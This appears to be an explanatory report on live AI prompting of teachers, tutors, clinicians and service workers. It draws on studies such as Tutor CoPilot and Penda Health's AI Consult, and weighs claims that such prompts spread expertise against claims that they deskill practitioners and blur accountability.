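# Live AI Prompting of Professionals and Its Effects on Judgment, Skill and Accountability

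## What live prompting is and what discretion means

Live AI prompting means using an AI system to advise a practitioner (a teacher, tutor, clinician, nurse, caseworker or support agent) while that person is with a client (a student, patient, customer or applicant). The advice may be a warning, a next step or the exact words to use.

Online maths tutoring is a simple example. A child types a wrong answer into a chat window, and the tutor presses a button. The software sends the last ten chat messages and the lesson topic to a language model, with names replaced by placeholders. The model suggests three replies, which only the tutor can see. One might ask the child to explain how they got the answer, and another might put the question more simply. The tutor can send a reply as it stands, edit it, ask for a new version, open a menu of other strategies, or ignore the suggestions and type something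 else.

In *Tutor CoPilot* (2025), Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues tested the AI tool of that name at FEV Tutor, a company that taught by chat. Its tutors had often responded to students' mistakes with stock lines such as "Incorrect" or "Please try again." The researchers gave the tool to 388 of 783 tutors for about seven weeks in spring 2024, and those tutors' students passed slightly more end-of-lesson quizzes. FEV Tutor had closed by January 2025, but other companies, including Eedi, have adapted the idea, according to J-PAL's *Human-AI Cooperation to Improve Tutoring in the United States*.

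### From the clinic to the earpiece

Wang and colleagues note that AI had already given new call-centre workers similar help, offering suggestions fitted to the call. Conversations in call centres are more structured than lessons.

Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses prompts as a check. Its program AI Consult reviews a clinician's notes during the visit. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025), each time the clinician moves on from a key field of the electronic record (complaint, notes, tests, diagnosis, medicines), the software sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o model, which returns a colour. Green appears as a tick, yellow as a bell that the clinician may open or ignore, and red as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

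Michigan Public (2026) reports that a Nairobi clinician named Njeri heard a whoosh through the stethoscope while examining an infant and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri credits the tool and believes that on any other day the child would have gone home. This single case doesn't show how often the tool helps clinicians catch such problems. Clinicians with AI Consult made fewer errors in Penda's first large comparison, but a later randomised trial found no significant drop in treatment failures.

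Some Burger King workers can ask an AI voice called Patty, which they hear through their headsets, how to make a menu item. According to Durbin (2026), in *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets that will track the friendliness of drive-through*, the chain was testing the headsets in 500 US restaurants in February 2026 and planned to offer the wider software platform to all its US restaurants later that year.

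Live prompting is less developed in classrooms. Swivl sells the M2, a device that gives teachers tips during a lesson, but only part of what it does is prompting, since many of the advertised features (recaps, translations, jokes) are for students. A real conversational partner for teachers was still a prototype in mid-2026. *AIED's Unfinished Mission* (2026) describes one, *Project Keating*, which would also let teachers direct the tutoring software, for instance by telling it to add some easy warm-up exercises that day.

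A teacher who hears a voice in an earpiece may well be hearing a human coach. Coaches have long used "bug-in-ear" sets to talk to teachers mid-lesson. An official in North Carolina's education department told Education Week (2019) that teachers there took the feedback and changed their practice within five to ten minutes. One commercial version, Real Time Teacher Coaching, pairs the earpiece with a classroom-management method called the No-Nonsense Nurturer. It comes from CT3, a company that Kristyn Klei Borrero and the consultant Lee Canter founded in 2009 (Miami University, 2019). Explaining why CT3 coaches live, Leah Pearson of the company argued in Colorado Public Radio's *Does Coaching Teachers in Real Time Help Students Learn?* (2016) that students who are already behind can't wait for a teacher to learn by trial. By then teachers in 16 Denver schools had worn the earpiece.

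Metro Nashville Public Schools is now trying the same model, which the district's contract calls "comprehensive professional development". A coach watches the lesson and speaks short prompts, such as a suggestion to check whether students have understood before they leave. TN Ed Report's *Can You Hear Me Now?* (2025) described a pilot that December and predicted a poor reception. By September 2026, the education blogger Weber was describing the coaching as the district's new approach for the year in *Somebody Is Always in the Teacher's Ear* (2026). The district has bought the equipment, and CT3 trains school coaches and administrators to continue without CT3's help. A district spokesperson presented the coaching as part of a "menu of options", particularly for schools that receive extra academic support.

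The Nashville coach is a person, so the programme can't show whether AI advice is good. It is still useful evidence about live prompting because the teacher is in the same position. A suggestion arrives mid-lesson, and the teacher has a second or two to decide whether to follow it while the class waits.

### Live prompts, scripts and later feedback

A live prompt is advice or wording that a practitioner receives during an encounter, in time to use it there. That timing can be hard to achieve. In the first pilot of Tutor CoPilot, replies took more than 30 seconds, which frustrated tutors so much that Wang and colleagues reworked the system before the trial. Penda also decided that quick answers mattered more than the better reasoning of slower models.

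A script is wording or steps that someone fixes before the encounter, with a typical client in mind, and expects the practitioner to follow. Some tools have features of both scripts and live prompts. Before AI Consult, Penda had put decision trees into its record software, which showed reminders for some common conditions. The reminders appeared during the visit, like a live prompt, but followed rules written long before it, like a script. Korom and colleagues report that within a year, alongside other quality work, adherence to national guidelines at Penda rose from 40% to over 90%. Clinicians still had large gaps in history-taking and diagnosis because fixed rules couldn't cover the variety of patients they saw.

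Live coaching can also become scripted. Big Education Ape (2015), a blog hostile to CT3's method, cites the educator Peter Greene, who called the No-Nonsense Nurturer the latest version of "scripted" lessons. This is a critic's label, but it is partly fair, because a coach can respond to what is happening in a class at that moment and still draw every prompt from one fixed method.

Unlike feedback given after the event, a live prompt becomes part of the decision. Teachers in the same Nashville district can also record a lesson with TeachFX and get an AI report on it in minutes. *AI-enhanced coaching* (The Learning Professional, 2026) describes similar platforms that give teachers private reports on matters such as how long they wait for an answer and how many open-ended questions they ask. *Real Time Coaching During Instructional Observation*, a conference abstract from April 2026, argues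 for the earpiece instead, because feedback after the lesson comes late and the teacher has to remember it and apply it another day. That is true, but later feedback also leaves the teacher's decisions alone during the lesson and allows time to disagree.

### Four features

Live prompting tools differ on four features that matter for judgment: who triggers the prompt, whether it comes before or after the practitioner's own judgment, whether following it is optional in practice, and who sees the record of adherence. Adherence is the share of prompts that a practitioner follows. In schools, people call close adherence to a script "fidelity".

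Penda has tried both prompts that clinicians request and prompts that appear automatically. In the first version of AI Consult, from February 2024, clinicians clicked a button to ask for feedback, which they did in about 60% of visits. Staff who audited 100 cases found no harmful advice but many cases where the clinician didn't act on correct advice, so in January 2025 Penda made the checks automatic. With a button, practitioners have to know when they need help, and someone who has missed something doesn't. Automatic prompts avoid this problem, but people may start to ignore a tool that interrupts too often. In early testing, red alerts fired too readily over missing details in the patient's history, and Penda had to loosen the threshold. Swivl promises both kinds of prompt. It says M2 "sits quietly on the sidelines until you need it", yet the first use on the company's list is a reminder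 the teacher hasn't asked for, such as "Try the scaffolding technique now!"

Whether a prompt comes before or after the practitioner's own judgment depends on what that judgment consists of. Molly Fisher of Rowan University, a guest in EdSurge's *A New Classroom Use for Artificial Intelligence*, studies what researchers call professional noticing, in which a teacher watches how a student works, judges how much the student has understood, and chooses the next question. A prompt can come before any of these steps. AI Consult comments after the clinician has written something down. Tutor CoPilot is harder to classify. Tutors pressed the button while the child was still working on the problem in nearly half of cases, and after the child had made an attempt in about 40%. Some of those tutors probably had a reply in mind and wanted a better one, while others may have had none, and it's impossible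 to tell which from a log of clicks.

A prompt that waits for the practitioner's judgment can also come too late. Penda first ran its checks when the patient left for the pharmacy or the laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and taking it back was awkward. Penda therefore moved the checks earlier, to after the clinician has typed a view and ideally before the patient has heard it.

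The makers of Tutor CoPilot and AI Consult both leave the final choice to the practitioner, so how people use the tools distinguishes them better than the makers' descriptions do. Nobody reminded FEV's tutors to use Tutor CoPilot. They used it in about 29% of the sessions where they had it, and 149 of the 388 never pressed the button, so using it appears to have been a free choice. (The 29% is a rate of use, not adherence, which would be the share of suggestions that tutors went on to send.) AI Consult puts more pressure on clinicians, though well short of coercion. They must acknowledge a red alert but don't have to follow it, and Penda actively encouraged them to use the tool.

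A record of how closely practitioners follow the prompts may go to nobody, to the practitioners themselves, to researchers or to managers. Each time a tutor used Tutor CoPilot, researchers received a time stamp, the preceding chat and the suggestion. Burger King's system can count how often workers say "welcome", "please" and "thank you" and report this to managers. The company told Durbin that it is not "scoring individuals or enforcing scripts". Fisher (2026), in *Burger King Uses AI to Score "Friendliness" at the Drive-Thru*, reports that the system generates "friendliness scores" and sees this as a familiar call-centre practice that has spread to restaurants. Both accounts could be accurate, but if managers can see the count, workers have a reason to say "please" even if the company doesn't enforce a script.

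### Discretion and accountability

Discretion is the practitioner's real power to choose among courses of action, including the choice not to follow a prompt. Suppose a school's written policy lets a teacher disregard prompts spoken into their ear, but the prompts come from the assistant principal, who will write the teacher's evaluation in the spring and who asks after each lesson why the teacher passed over particular suggestions. The teacher then has very little discretion, despite the policy. A log of the lessons would not show this, except perhaps through an adherence rate close to 100%.

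The example is invented, but CT3 does train administrators as coaches, and Weber asks the Nashville district whether it keeps coaching apart from formal evaluation and discipline. Weber also asks whether taking part is effectively mandatory, and whether a teacher can decline a prompt that doesn't fit what is happening in the room. Other questions are whether the teacher helps choose the target, whether the prompts are brief and few, and whether each session includes preparation beforehand and reflection afterward. Finally, Weber asks whether the district will measure success by student learning or by teacher compliance, and whether the coaching aims to prepare teachers to work without a coach.

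Weber doesn't oppose the earpiece itself, and accepts that a new teacher who struggles to give clear directions might benefit from a short reminder. The questions about evaluation and refusal apply almost unchanged to AI prompts, but the questions about who is speaking are harder to answer for an AI. Weber asks what the coach knows about the subject, the age group and the curriculum, and who has the final say when the coach's strategy conflicts with the teacher's judgment. A district can answer the first of these with a CV if the coach is human, but not if the coach is an AI.

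Accountability means having to explain a decision and bear its consequences. It is tied to discretion, because it is fair to hold practitioners accountable for a choice only if they had one. When Korom and colleagues write that all final decisions remain the clinician's, they protect the clinician's freedom and also make the clinician accountable. The clinician will have to explain a mistake whether it came from dismissing a correct red alert or following a bad one. This is reasonable if the clinician has real discretion, but if that discretion is only formal, the clinician answers for decisions that somebody else in effect made.

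People who study, sell or work under live prompts tend to take one of three positions. The first is that prompts spread expertise by giving an inexperienced practitioner the help of a better one when it matters. The second is that prompts take judgment out of the work, because a practitioner who is always given the next move gets out of the habit of finding it. The third is that the prompt's design determines its effect, so the same advice can support a practitioner's judgment or replace it depending on who asks for it, when it arrives, how hard it is to refuse and who is watching.

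## The case that prompts spread expertise

People who see live prompts as a way to spread expertise object that how well a client fares now depends too much on which practitioner happens to be free. The economist David Autor takes the idea furthest in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*. He argues that earlier computers made information easy to get and so raised the value of the minority who make decisions with it, such as doctors, lawyers and professors. He says AI could reverse this by giving "real-time guidance and guardrails" to people with less elite training, who could then make some of those decisions themselves. Autor presents this as attainable but doesn't forecast that it will happen.

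The argument for live prompts in particular is that practitioners vary widely in skill, and clients mostly can't choose among them. Training could narrow the gap, but it is expensive and doesn't help a client who is already waiting. If prompts during an encounter can convey what the best practitioners do, a weak practitioner's client gets some of the benefit of a strong one.

### Uneven practitioners and clients who can't choose

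In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied more than 5,000 agents who gave technical support by chat for a large software company. Most worked in the Philippines, and their customers were small businesses in the United States. Chats averaged 40 minutes, much of it spent working out what was wrong. Top agents often asked more questions before diagnosing the problem, which took longer at first but made them less likely to waste time fixing the wrong one. Customers could not request one of these agents, because the company sent each chat to whoever was available. According to Wang and colleagues, FEV Tutor similarly matched children with an available tutor when they logged in, and the pairings changed often.

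Professionals working without prompts can judge the same case very differently. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) defines noise as variability in judgments that should be identical. In an experiment Kahneman described to UBS, the Swiss bank, 208 US federal judges sentenced the same defendants on paper. The average sentence was seven years, and the average gap between two judges was four years. In child protection, where caseworkers now get AI advice, some case managers place children in foster care far more readily than their colleagues do, according to an extract from the book in Marketplace's *When noise influences decision making* (2021). The children these managers placed tended to fare worse in later life, with more delinquency and lower earnings.

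The book distinguishes three kinds of noise, and strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* illustrates them. Level noise is a difference between people's averages, as when one judge is harsher than another across all bank robberies. Pattern noise is a difference between people on a particular case, as when two underwriters price the same insurance policy differently. Occasion noise is a difference within one person, as when a radiologist reads the same mammogram differently on two days. Training the weakest practitioners would mostly reduce level noise. A live prompt could in principle reduce all three, because it is given during each case, including when a good practitioner is having a bad day.

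But noise is a weaker argument for spreading expertise than the foster care finding, which connects the variation in decisions to what happened to the children. Two judges' sentences can differ by four years without either being the better judge. Noise is a reason to want consistency, but decisions can also be consistent because everyone follows the same wrong prompt and makes the same error.

Kahneman also limited the term "noise" to settings where people's judgments are meant to agree. In The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise*, he described it as "the variability where you don't want it", and a range of opinion is desirable in many situations. Two judges should give the same sentence for the same crime, but it's much less clear that two tutors should say the same thing to two children who both think that 15 minus 6 is 11.

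### Training that comes too late

The usual remedy for uneven practitioners is to train them. Much professional training takes place outside teaching hours, when many part-time educators can't attend, and follows a fixed syllabus that may not match a beginner's difficulties. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that coaching costs at least $4,800 per teacher per year, and they put the cost of Tutor CoPilot at about $20 per tutor per year. The comparison somewhat favors the software, because the $20 reflects tutors' light use of it.

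The economics of training are worse in call centres because many agents leave. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates that 60% of agents leave each year, costing $10,000 to $20,000 each, and that the average supervisor spends at least 20 hours a week coaching weaker agents. At the software company, managers gave each agent feedback in a weekly meeting, which was too late to help customers whose chats had already gone badly.

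FEV's tutors were full-time employees who had been at the company for about two years on average and had been trained in how to respond to mistakes without immediately giving away the answer. Many still sent stock replies. Perhaps they knew the advice but couldn't turn it into a sentence while a child waited, or the stock reply was quicker. Either way, the prompts were an alternative to stock replies, so supporters can fairly say that the software often had little judgment to displace.

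### Learning from the best agents

For the software company's assistant, a separate AI firm took a language model from OpenAI's GPT family and trained it further on a large set of past chats. Each chat carried labels for its outcome, such as whether the agent solved the problem and how long that took. The AI firm also flagged the chats of agents whom the software company considered top performers. The model could then learn which replies tended to go with good results, and how the best agents asked questions, explained things and calmed people down. In another round of training, the AI firm favoured replies that showed empathy or offered the right technical documents, and discouraged unprofessional language.

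During a chat, the assistant uses the conversation so far to suggest replies, which only the agent sees, along with links to the company's technical documents. The right reply can depend on what the customer said earlier. Suppose a customer can't track employees' hours on business trips. If the customer has mentioned having the premium version of the software, something is broken and the agent has to find out what. If the customer has the standard version, they need to upgrade, because that version lacks the feature. Other suggestions are much simpler, such as "Happy to help you get this fixed asap," which the model had learned to associate with good outcomes.

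When the assistant has too little training data for a situation, it shows no suggestion. This lowers the risk of confident but unfounded advice, but it also leaves agents to answer alone in situations where the company has little past experience.

A large part of this method's appeal is that nobody had to ask the top agents to explain what they did. But it needs a believable outcome label for each conversation. A support chat more or less has one, since by the end the customer can either log in or not. A tutoring session has a quiz at best, and you can't tell from a quiz which of the tutor's messages helped.

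### Asking teachers what they noticed

Tutor CoPilot's makers therefore turned to experts, using a method from Wang, Zhang and colleagues' *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making* (2023). They named the method Bridge, but this report uses "think-aloud method" to avoid confusion with the unrelated Kenyan schools of that name. It is a form of cognitive task analysis, which uses observation and interviews to uncover the thinking behind skilled work.

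Two experienced maths teachers received about 20 excerpts a week from real tutoring chats in which a child had made a mistake. They rewrote the tutor's reply to make it more useful and caring, then met a researcher to discuss three questions: what they noticed, how they wanted to react, and why. After four meetings, it was clear that the teachers often guessed what the child had understood before choosing what to say. The questions became three steps: infer the error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind the strategy. Two other teachers then used the steps easily on their own replies.

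Each step has a list of options. The error might be a guess, a misread question, a careless slip, or a right idea that the child hasn't quite carried through. Strategies include asking a question, giving a hint, simplifying the problem and working through an example. Intention is a separate step because a teacher can use the same strategy for different purposes, such as asking a question to hint at the mistake or to find out what the child is thinking. The language model receives the conversation and the choice from each list, then writes a reply that fits them.

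To test the method, Wang and colleagues asked other teachers to compare new replies with the original tutors' replies, without telling them who or what had written each one. The teachers scored their preference from −2 to 2, where a positive score meant they would rather use the new reply.

| Who wrote the reply | Average preference score |
| --- | --- |
| Experienced teachers | 1.26 |
| GPT-4, choosing its own error, strategy and intention | 1.02 |
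| GPT-4, with an experienced teacher's choices | 0.95 |
| GPT-4, with no steps | 0.54 |
| GPT-4, with random choices | 0.32 |

GPT-4 did about as well with its own choices as with a teacher's, so it needed the experts' list of things to decide first, but not an expert to diagnose each child. This is good evidence that some of what experienced teachers know can be passed on in a reusable form. Random choices scored poorly, which shows that the steps help only when the choices fit the child.

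In one example, a child said that 15 minus 6 is 11. Without the steps, GPT-4 congratulated the child on a correct answer. Given a teacher's choices, it split 15 into 10 and 5 and worked from there. Newer models are much less likely to get the sum wrong, but the 2023 results also showed a broader pattern. GPT-4 tended to praise effort when it didn't have the steps, and more often asked children to explain their reasoning when it did.

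Teachers rated the replies as text, and no child saw them. Wang and colleagues also warn that distilling experts' thinking loses some of it. The teachers in the study varied their choices more than the models did, so a tutor who leaves every choice to the software will probably get a narrower range of strategies than a good teacher would use. Tutor CoPilot's menu of strategies partly addresses this, since tutors who know the child can choose for themselves.

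When building the full dataset, the experienced teachers spent two to ten minutes on each example. Some of that time went to filling in labels, but a tutor still can't spend ten minutes on a reply while a child waits. The strongest reason to prompt people live may be that a prompt can bring the results of slow thinking into a fast exchange. This helps even a practitioner who would eventually have found the same reply.

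*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports that tutors in UK classrooms who supervised replies drafted by Google's LearnLM model came to see it as a source of expert-level teaching insight. However, 14 of the 17 tutors surveyed chose being able to support several students at once as its most useful feature.

### Knowledge that experts can't put into words

A serious objection to the idea of capturing expertise in prompts is that experts can't say everything they know. "We can know more than we can tell," as the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966. People ride bicycles and recognise faces without being able to state the rules. In *Can Education be Standardized?*, a study of the Bridge schools, Gray-Lobe, Keats and colleagues (2022) acknowledge the objection that teaching may depend on complex social interactions that no set of instructions can encode. If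 so, prompts would pass on only the part of expertise that was easy to write down, which beginners might already get from a manual.

Supporters reply that this was a problem for older software, because a programmer had to spell out every rule, whereas a language model learns from examples. Brynjolfsson and colleagues imagine asking a model to write an email refusing an employee a raise. The email will probably be professional and conciliatory, although no programmer has defined "conciliatory" or specified when an email should be. Autor compares traditional programs to a classical performer who plays only the notes on the page, and AI to a jazz musician who has absorbed enough music to improvise.

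This reply is hard to answer as a matter of principle, but it fits some systems better than others.

 

The call-centre assistant fits this argument best, because its model was trained on what top agents actually typed. The think-aloud method fits less clearly, because its teachers had to put their expertise into words. Whatever they couldn't explain in the weekly meetings never reached the menus, though the language model may supply some of it from its own training.

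Any such model is also limited to what the record contains, which heavily affects how much tacit knowledge it can pass on. In text support, the chat is nearly the whole encounter. In the tutoring data, the maths problem was sometimes on a shared whiteboard that the transcript left out. A doctor or a classroom teacher also responds to faces, hesitations and sounds, few of which reach any record. AI Consult works from the clinician's typed notes, so it can take a heart murmur into account only if the clinician has heard it and noted it.

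### Scripts and checklists

The idea that a few skilled designers can supply the words for many teachers is much older than language models. In the 1960s Siegfried Engelmann developed Direct Instruction, a method that teaches academic skills through scripted lessons. He believed students learn best when teaching is too clear to misinterpret, according to Education Week's *Scripting Success* (1999). Followers call this ideal "faultless communication".

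Spencer (2021), in *Ten Instructional Design Efforts to Help Behavior Analysts Take Up the Torch*, uses the word "vehicle" to show how to teach a concept through examples and non-examples. The teacher keeps the phrasing the same so that only the important part changes, as in "a bus is a vehicle" and "a bowl is not a vehicle". The first pairs look alike except for the feature that matters, such as a yellow school bus and a yellow shed with a curved roof. The teacher then shows vehicles that look very different from each other, such as a boat followed by a helicopter, so that the child doesn't conclude that vehicles are yellow or have wheels. Finally, the teacher shows something new to see whether the child can classify it.

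A lesson combines several sequences like this one. Spencer argues that this requires more decisions than anyone can make on the fly, even a well-trained and experienced teacher. Unlike the argument from uneven quality, this one applies to the best teacher in a school as much as to the worst. Stein and Rolf, who also advocate Direct Instruction, add that schools often encourage teachers to write their own programmes without formal training in designing them.

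Engelmann's scripts have an advantage over AI prompts because designers test the lessons on students and revise them based on the students' errors. The scripts then bring these lessons, which the University of Oregon's *What is Direct Instruction?* calls "polished stones", to other teachers. The theory also requires keeping the teaching constant, so that differences in how children respond reveal something about the children, as Athabasca University's *Engelmann's Theory of Instruction* explains. Nobody has tested a reply that a language model composes on the spot for one child. Researchers can test the strategy behind the reply, though, and Wang and colleagues suggest using Tutor CoPilot for such experiments.

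Supporters of Direct Instruction think the teacher still matters when the lesson is scripted. Muriel Berkeley, who directed a project supporting the method in Baltimore schools, compared teachers to actors, who interpret plays they didn't write. Engelmann estimated that most teachers needed about two years to master the delivery. Coaches visited monthly and stepped in mid-lesson when they saw a problem, so scripted teaching included live prompting long before AI.

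The Bridge schools apply the same thinking to a whole chain. Jay Kimmelman, a co-founder, wanted to "standardize everything" to operate like McDonald's. Gray-Lobe and colleagues, who include the Nobel laureate Michael Kremer, explain that developing a good lesson is a fixed cost, so a large chain can spread the work of a few highly skilled designers over many classrooms. Teachers receive the resulting guides on tablets, with instructions as detailed as when to erase the blackboard and when to praise. In one technique, "check, respond, leave", the teacher looks at a pupil's work, comments quickly and moves on to the next pupil. Bridge tests pupils up to seven times a year in each subject and uses the results to refine the guides.

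The case that prompts spread expertise is easier to make where work done without them is poor. Gray-Lobe and colleagues cite research in which only 40% of Kenyan primary teachers showed the minimum subject knowledge for their job, and teachers were missing from class on 47% of unannounced visits. A script is more likely to improve teaching there than in a school full of well-trained teachers.

Standardisation can also help experts, as the checklists used by pilots and surgeons show. Before the first cut, a surgical checklist has the team confirm basics such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. Every surgeon knows to do this, but the checklist guards against forgetting, so it helps even when everyone is equally expert. Penda's AI Consult does a similar job when it flags a missing detail in a clinician's notes.

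Unlike a surgical checklist, a detailed enough script lets an employer replace a professional with someone cheaper. Only 23% of the primary teachers Bridge employed in 2017 had a teaching certificate when they were hired. New teachers got ten days of training, and their total pay was between a fifth and a third of what public school teachers received. Gray-Lobe and colleagues describe this as part of the logic of standardisation, because following a lesson plan is simpler than devising one.

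Autor compares AI advice to a nail gun, which saves a roofer time but is dangerous for a hobbyist. He expects the advice to be just as hazardous for people without a foundation of training. His model for spreading expertise is the nurse practitioner, a registered nurse with an additional master's degree who can diagnose and prescribe, which only doctors once did. Creating that job took new training programmes, a certification system and a long fight over the law.

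Both plans spread expertise and could use the same software. But evidence that prompts help trained nurses or full-time tutors wouldn't show that an employer can skip the training. When a case doesn't match the script, or the assistant has too little data to offer a prompt, practitioners have only their own knowledge.

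## The case that prompts take judgment out of the work

The call-centre assistant learned from the chats of the company's best agents. People who favour prompts see this as a way of sharing what those agents know. Critics say the company collected that knowledge, put it into a system the company controls, and handed it back to the workforce one line at a time. They argue that a prompt can improve a conversation and still take the thinking out of the practitioner's job.

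### Planning the work and doing it

The classic account of how this happens is *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) by Harry Braverman, who had been a coppersmith before going into publishing. Its central chapters are a close reading of Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer behind "scientific management".

As a foreman at the Midvale steel works, Taylor found that the machinists agreed among themselves how fast to work and hid how fast they could go. He thought this was rational, since employers who saw higher output soon cut the rate per piece. The main obstacle to raising output was the foreman's lack of knowledge. Taylor estimated that the workers' combined knowledge and skill was ten times the foreman's, so a foreman could order them to work harder but couldn't tell them how.

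Taylor's remedy was for management to collect the workers' know-how and turn it into rules, move all planning into an office, and give each worker a task that specified what to do, how to do it, and how long to take. For metal cutting this took 26 years. Taylor identified twelve variables that a machinist has to weigh at a lathe, such as the hardness of the metal and the shape of the tool, ran between 30,000 and 50,000 tests, and reduced the results to a slide rule that gave the best combination. After that, machinists had to follow instructions based on the tests instead of relying on their own experience.

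Taylor's other famous case looks more like live prompting. At Bethlehem Steel, labourers each loaded about 12½ tons of pig iron a day, and Taylor calculated that a first-class man could load 47. He picked a man he called Schmidt, offered him $1.85 a day instead of $1.15, and had someone with a watch stand over him and tell him when to lift, walk and rest. By half past five Schmidt had loaded 47½ tons. The story is Taylor's own, and historians have doubted its details, but Braverman values it for its clarity. The only decisions in the job were about timing, so whoever dictated the timing made all of them.

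Braverman calls this the separation of conception from execution, in which one group works out what to do and another carries it out. The more usual phrase, "mental and manual labour", would not cover office work, which managers can divide in the same way. The workplace then runs like a hand, "watched, corrected, and controlled by a distant brain".

Part of the motive is cost. Taylor said openly that the system would reach its full potential only when men "of smaller calibre and attainments", and therefore cheaper, ran almost all the machines. The Bridge schools fit this pattern fairly well, since most of their teachers were uncertified and low-paid, although Bridge was staffing new schools rather than replacing skilled teachers in old ones.

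Braverman's term "deskilling" describes a change in the job. A machinist who follows the slide rule may still know how to cut metal without it, but the job no longer requires that knowledge, and the next person hired won't have it. Whether an individual's skill fades is a separate question, which researchers can test by switching the tool off.

Some readers have accused Braverman of nostalgia for craft work, but according to Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman's Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025), the book's introduction had already answered that charge. A better objection is that employers want profit, and control is only one way to get it. Some firms make more money by training people and giving them more freedom. A clinic chain like Penda, which built AI Consult to catch its clinicians' mistakes, has no obvious reason to want worse clinicians.

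### From the factory to the classroom

Michael Apple, an American education scholar, brought the argument into schools in *Curricular Form and the Logic of Technical Control* (1981). He was interested in the form of a curriculum more than its content, especially packaged materials that arrive with the goals, steps and tests already decided. Technical control is control built into the things people work with, as on an assembly line, so that no supervisor has to give an order. A teacher with ready-made lessons and no time to plan will probably teach those lessons.

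Apple thought that teachers gained skills as well as losing them. As planning left the job, they learned other skills, mainly in managing pupils and moving them through the material. He also expected mixed effects, because people in schools have a history of resisting this kind of control. Both qualifications apply to AI. A tutor who picks one of three suggested replies and edits it is still practising some skills, and the dispute is whether practice in choosing and editing makes up for the lost practice in composing.

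Teachers' advocates now make much the same complaint about "fidelity". Cara Furman, a former elementary school teacher who studies teachers' ethical decisions, writes in *Why being forced to precisely follow a curriculum harms teachers and students* (Youth Today) that the word comes from science, where researchers follow a protocol exactly to get reliable results. In a school it may mean reading from a script, using a prescribed tone, or teaching a particular page on a particular day. Furman interviewed 12 teachers, mostly in rural towns in the north-eastern United States. Nine worked in public schools or publicly funded child care, and eight of them had faced pressure to follow a curriculum exactly. Some of the pressure came from colleagues, and some from administrators who threatened punishment or dismissal.

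One of these teachers once had to read a preschool class a book that mentioned crossing busy city streets. The children lived in the country and didn't understand it, so she went beyond the curriculum and took them out to the car park to practise crossing and listen to the traffic.

In England the argument is about "standardised curricula", the ready-made lesson plans, slides and quizzes that school trusts and companies supply. *Just teach the thing that we tell you* (Yarker, 2025) discusses a National Education Union report based on a survey of more than 1,600 members and about 40 interviews. Teachers who used these packages reported less control over the content of their lessons. One received a scathing observation for simplifying the language on some slides to suit the students. Another skipped the set questions to talk to the class, and observers objected that everyone had to ask the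 same five questions. Yarker adds that the packages present research as an authority to accept, when teachers should be questioning it.

These accounts are good evidence that some schools punish teachers for adapting lessons. They are weaker evidence of how common this is, because a union was asking its own members about a practice it criticises. They also don't show that pupils learned less.

Advocates of this view also concede that some teachers benefit from more direction. Gibbs (2025), in *How we dumbed down teaching*, quotes a warning by Kevan Collins, a board member at England's education department, about a "narrow compliance culture" in some schools. When Gibbs taught *Macbeth* to two classes in the same year group, they reached different but equally defensible views of Macbeth's downfall, neither of which was in the plan. But Gibbs, who is director of education at a Manchester school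 trust, also thinks that inexperienced or struggling teachers often need less autonomy for a while. Rettig, in *Scripted curriculum checks box, but doesn't help students*, objects to principals' "fidelity checks" but accepts that scripts help new and provisionally licensed teachers.

Rettig's explanation of why American schools have so many teachers with little training is the most worrying part. Experienced teachers leave, partly for lack of autonomy. Schools replace them with people who have less training, and superintendents give those people scripts. If the scripts then drive out more of the experienced teachers, schools will hire more replacements and use more scripts. A school system can end up this way with the cheaper workers Taylor wanted, even if nobody intends it.

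### Reading the situation

The trip to the car park is a fair example of what the philosopher Donald Schön called reflection-in-action. Schön (1983), in *From Technical Rationality to Reflection-in-Action*, a chapter of *The Reflective Practitioner*, argues against the idea that professionals mainly apply research-based techniques to problems. Techniques help once somebody has decided what the problem is. Engineers can work out how best to build a road after someone has settled which road to build, a decision that involves geography, money and politics. If the road then destroys a neighbourhood, they again have to decide what the problem is. Schön calls this work problem setting, in which professionals name the things they will attend to and frame the context in which they will attend to them.

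Schön agrees with Polanyi that skilled people mostly act on knowledge they can't put into words. He argues that they usually start to think about what they are doing when something surprises them.

His best illustration is an experiment by the psychologists Bärbel Inhelder and Annette Karmiloff-Smith, who asked children to balance wooden blocks on a metal bar. Some blocks had a weight at one end, which wasn't always visible. Children of six or seven first tried to balance every block at its middle. When the weighted ones fell, some children tried the middle again, more carefully, and eventually declared those blocks impossible to balance. Others, mostly seven or eight years old, started to move the visibly weighted blocks off-centre and then, with many pauses, those with hidden weights. In the end they lifted each block to feel its weight before putting it down, and placed it almost correctly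 the first time.

If an adult had told each child exactly where to put each block, every block would have balanced, and the children might well have gone on believing that things balance in the middle. Constant prompts raise a similar worry. A failed attempt starts the thinking, and a good prompt supplies the right move before the wrong one has failed. A tutor who is given a sensible reply to a child's baffling answer doesn't have to puzzle over it. Unlike most objections to AI advice, this one gets stronger as the advice gets better, because better advice prevents more of the failures that would have started the thinking.

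It also connects two quite different writers. In a passage from the book that Matuschak reproduces in public notes, a practitioner who reflects in action "does not separate thinking from doing". Braverman thought the purpose of modern management was to separate them.

Schön's evidence is mostly description, though, and doesn't compare the clients of reflective practitioners with anyone else's. Kinsella (2007) suggests that his theory became popular in nursing and social care partly because it acknowledged practitioners' experience. That is a reason for some caution, since people like to hear that their experience counts. Dix (2010) agreed with much of the book but was uneasy about its "adversarial dualism between science and practice".

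Schön also admits that practitioners can stop reflecting even when no software is involved. Someone who sees the same kinds of case for years meets fewer surprises and acts more and more automatically. Some professionals protect their routines by ignoring whatever doesn't fit, or by filing awkward clients under labels such as "problem tenant" or "rebellious child". A prompt that disagrees with such a practitioner could be the surprise that makes them reflect again. Penda's red alert is meant to work roughly this way.

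### Policy made in small choices

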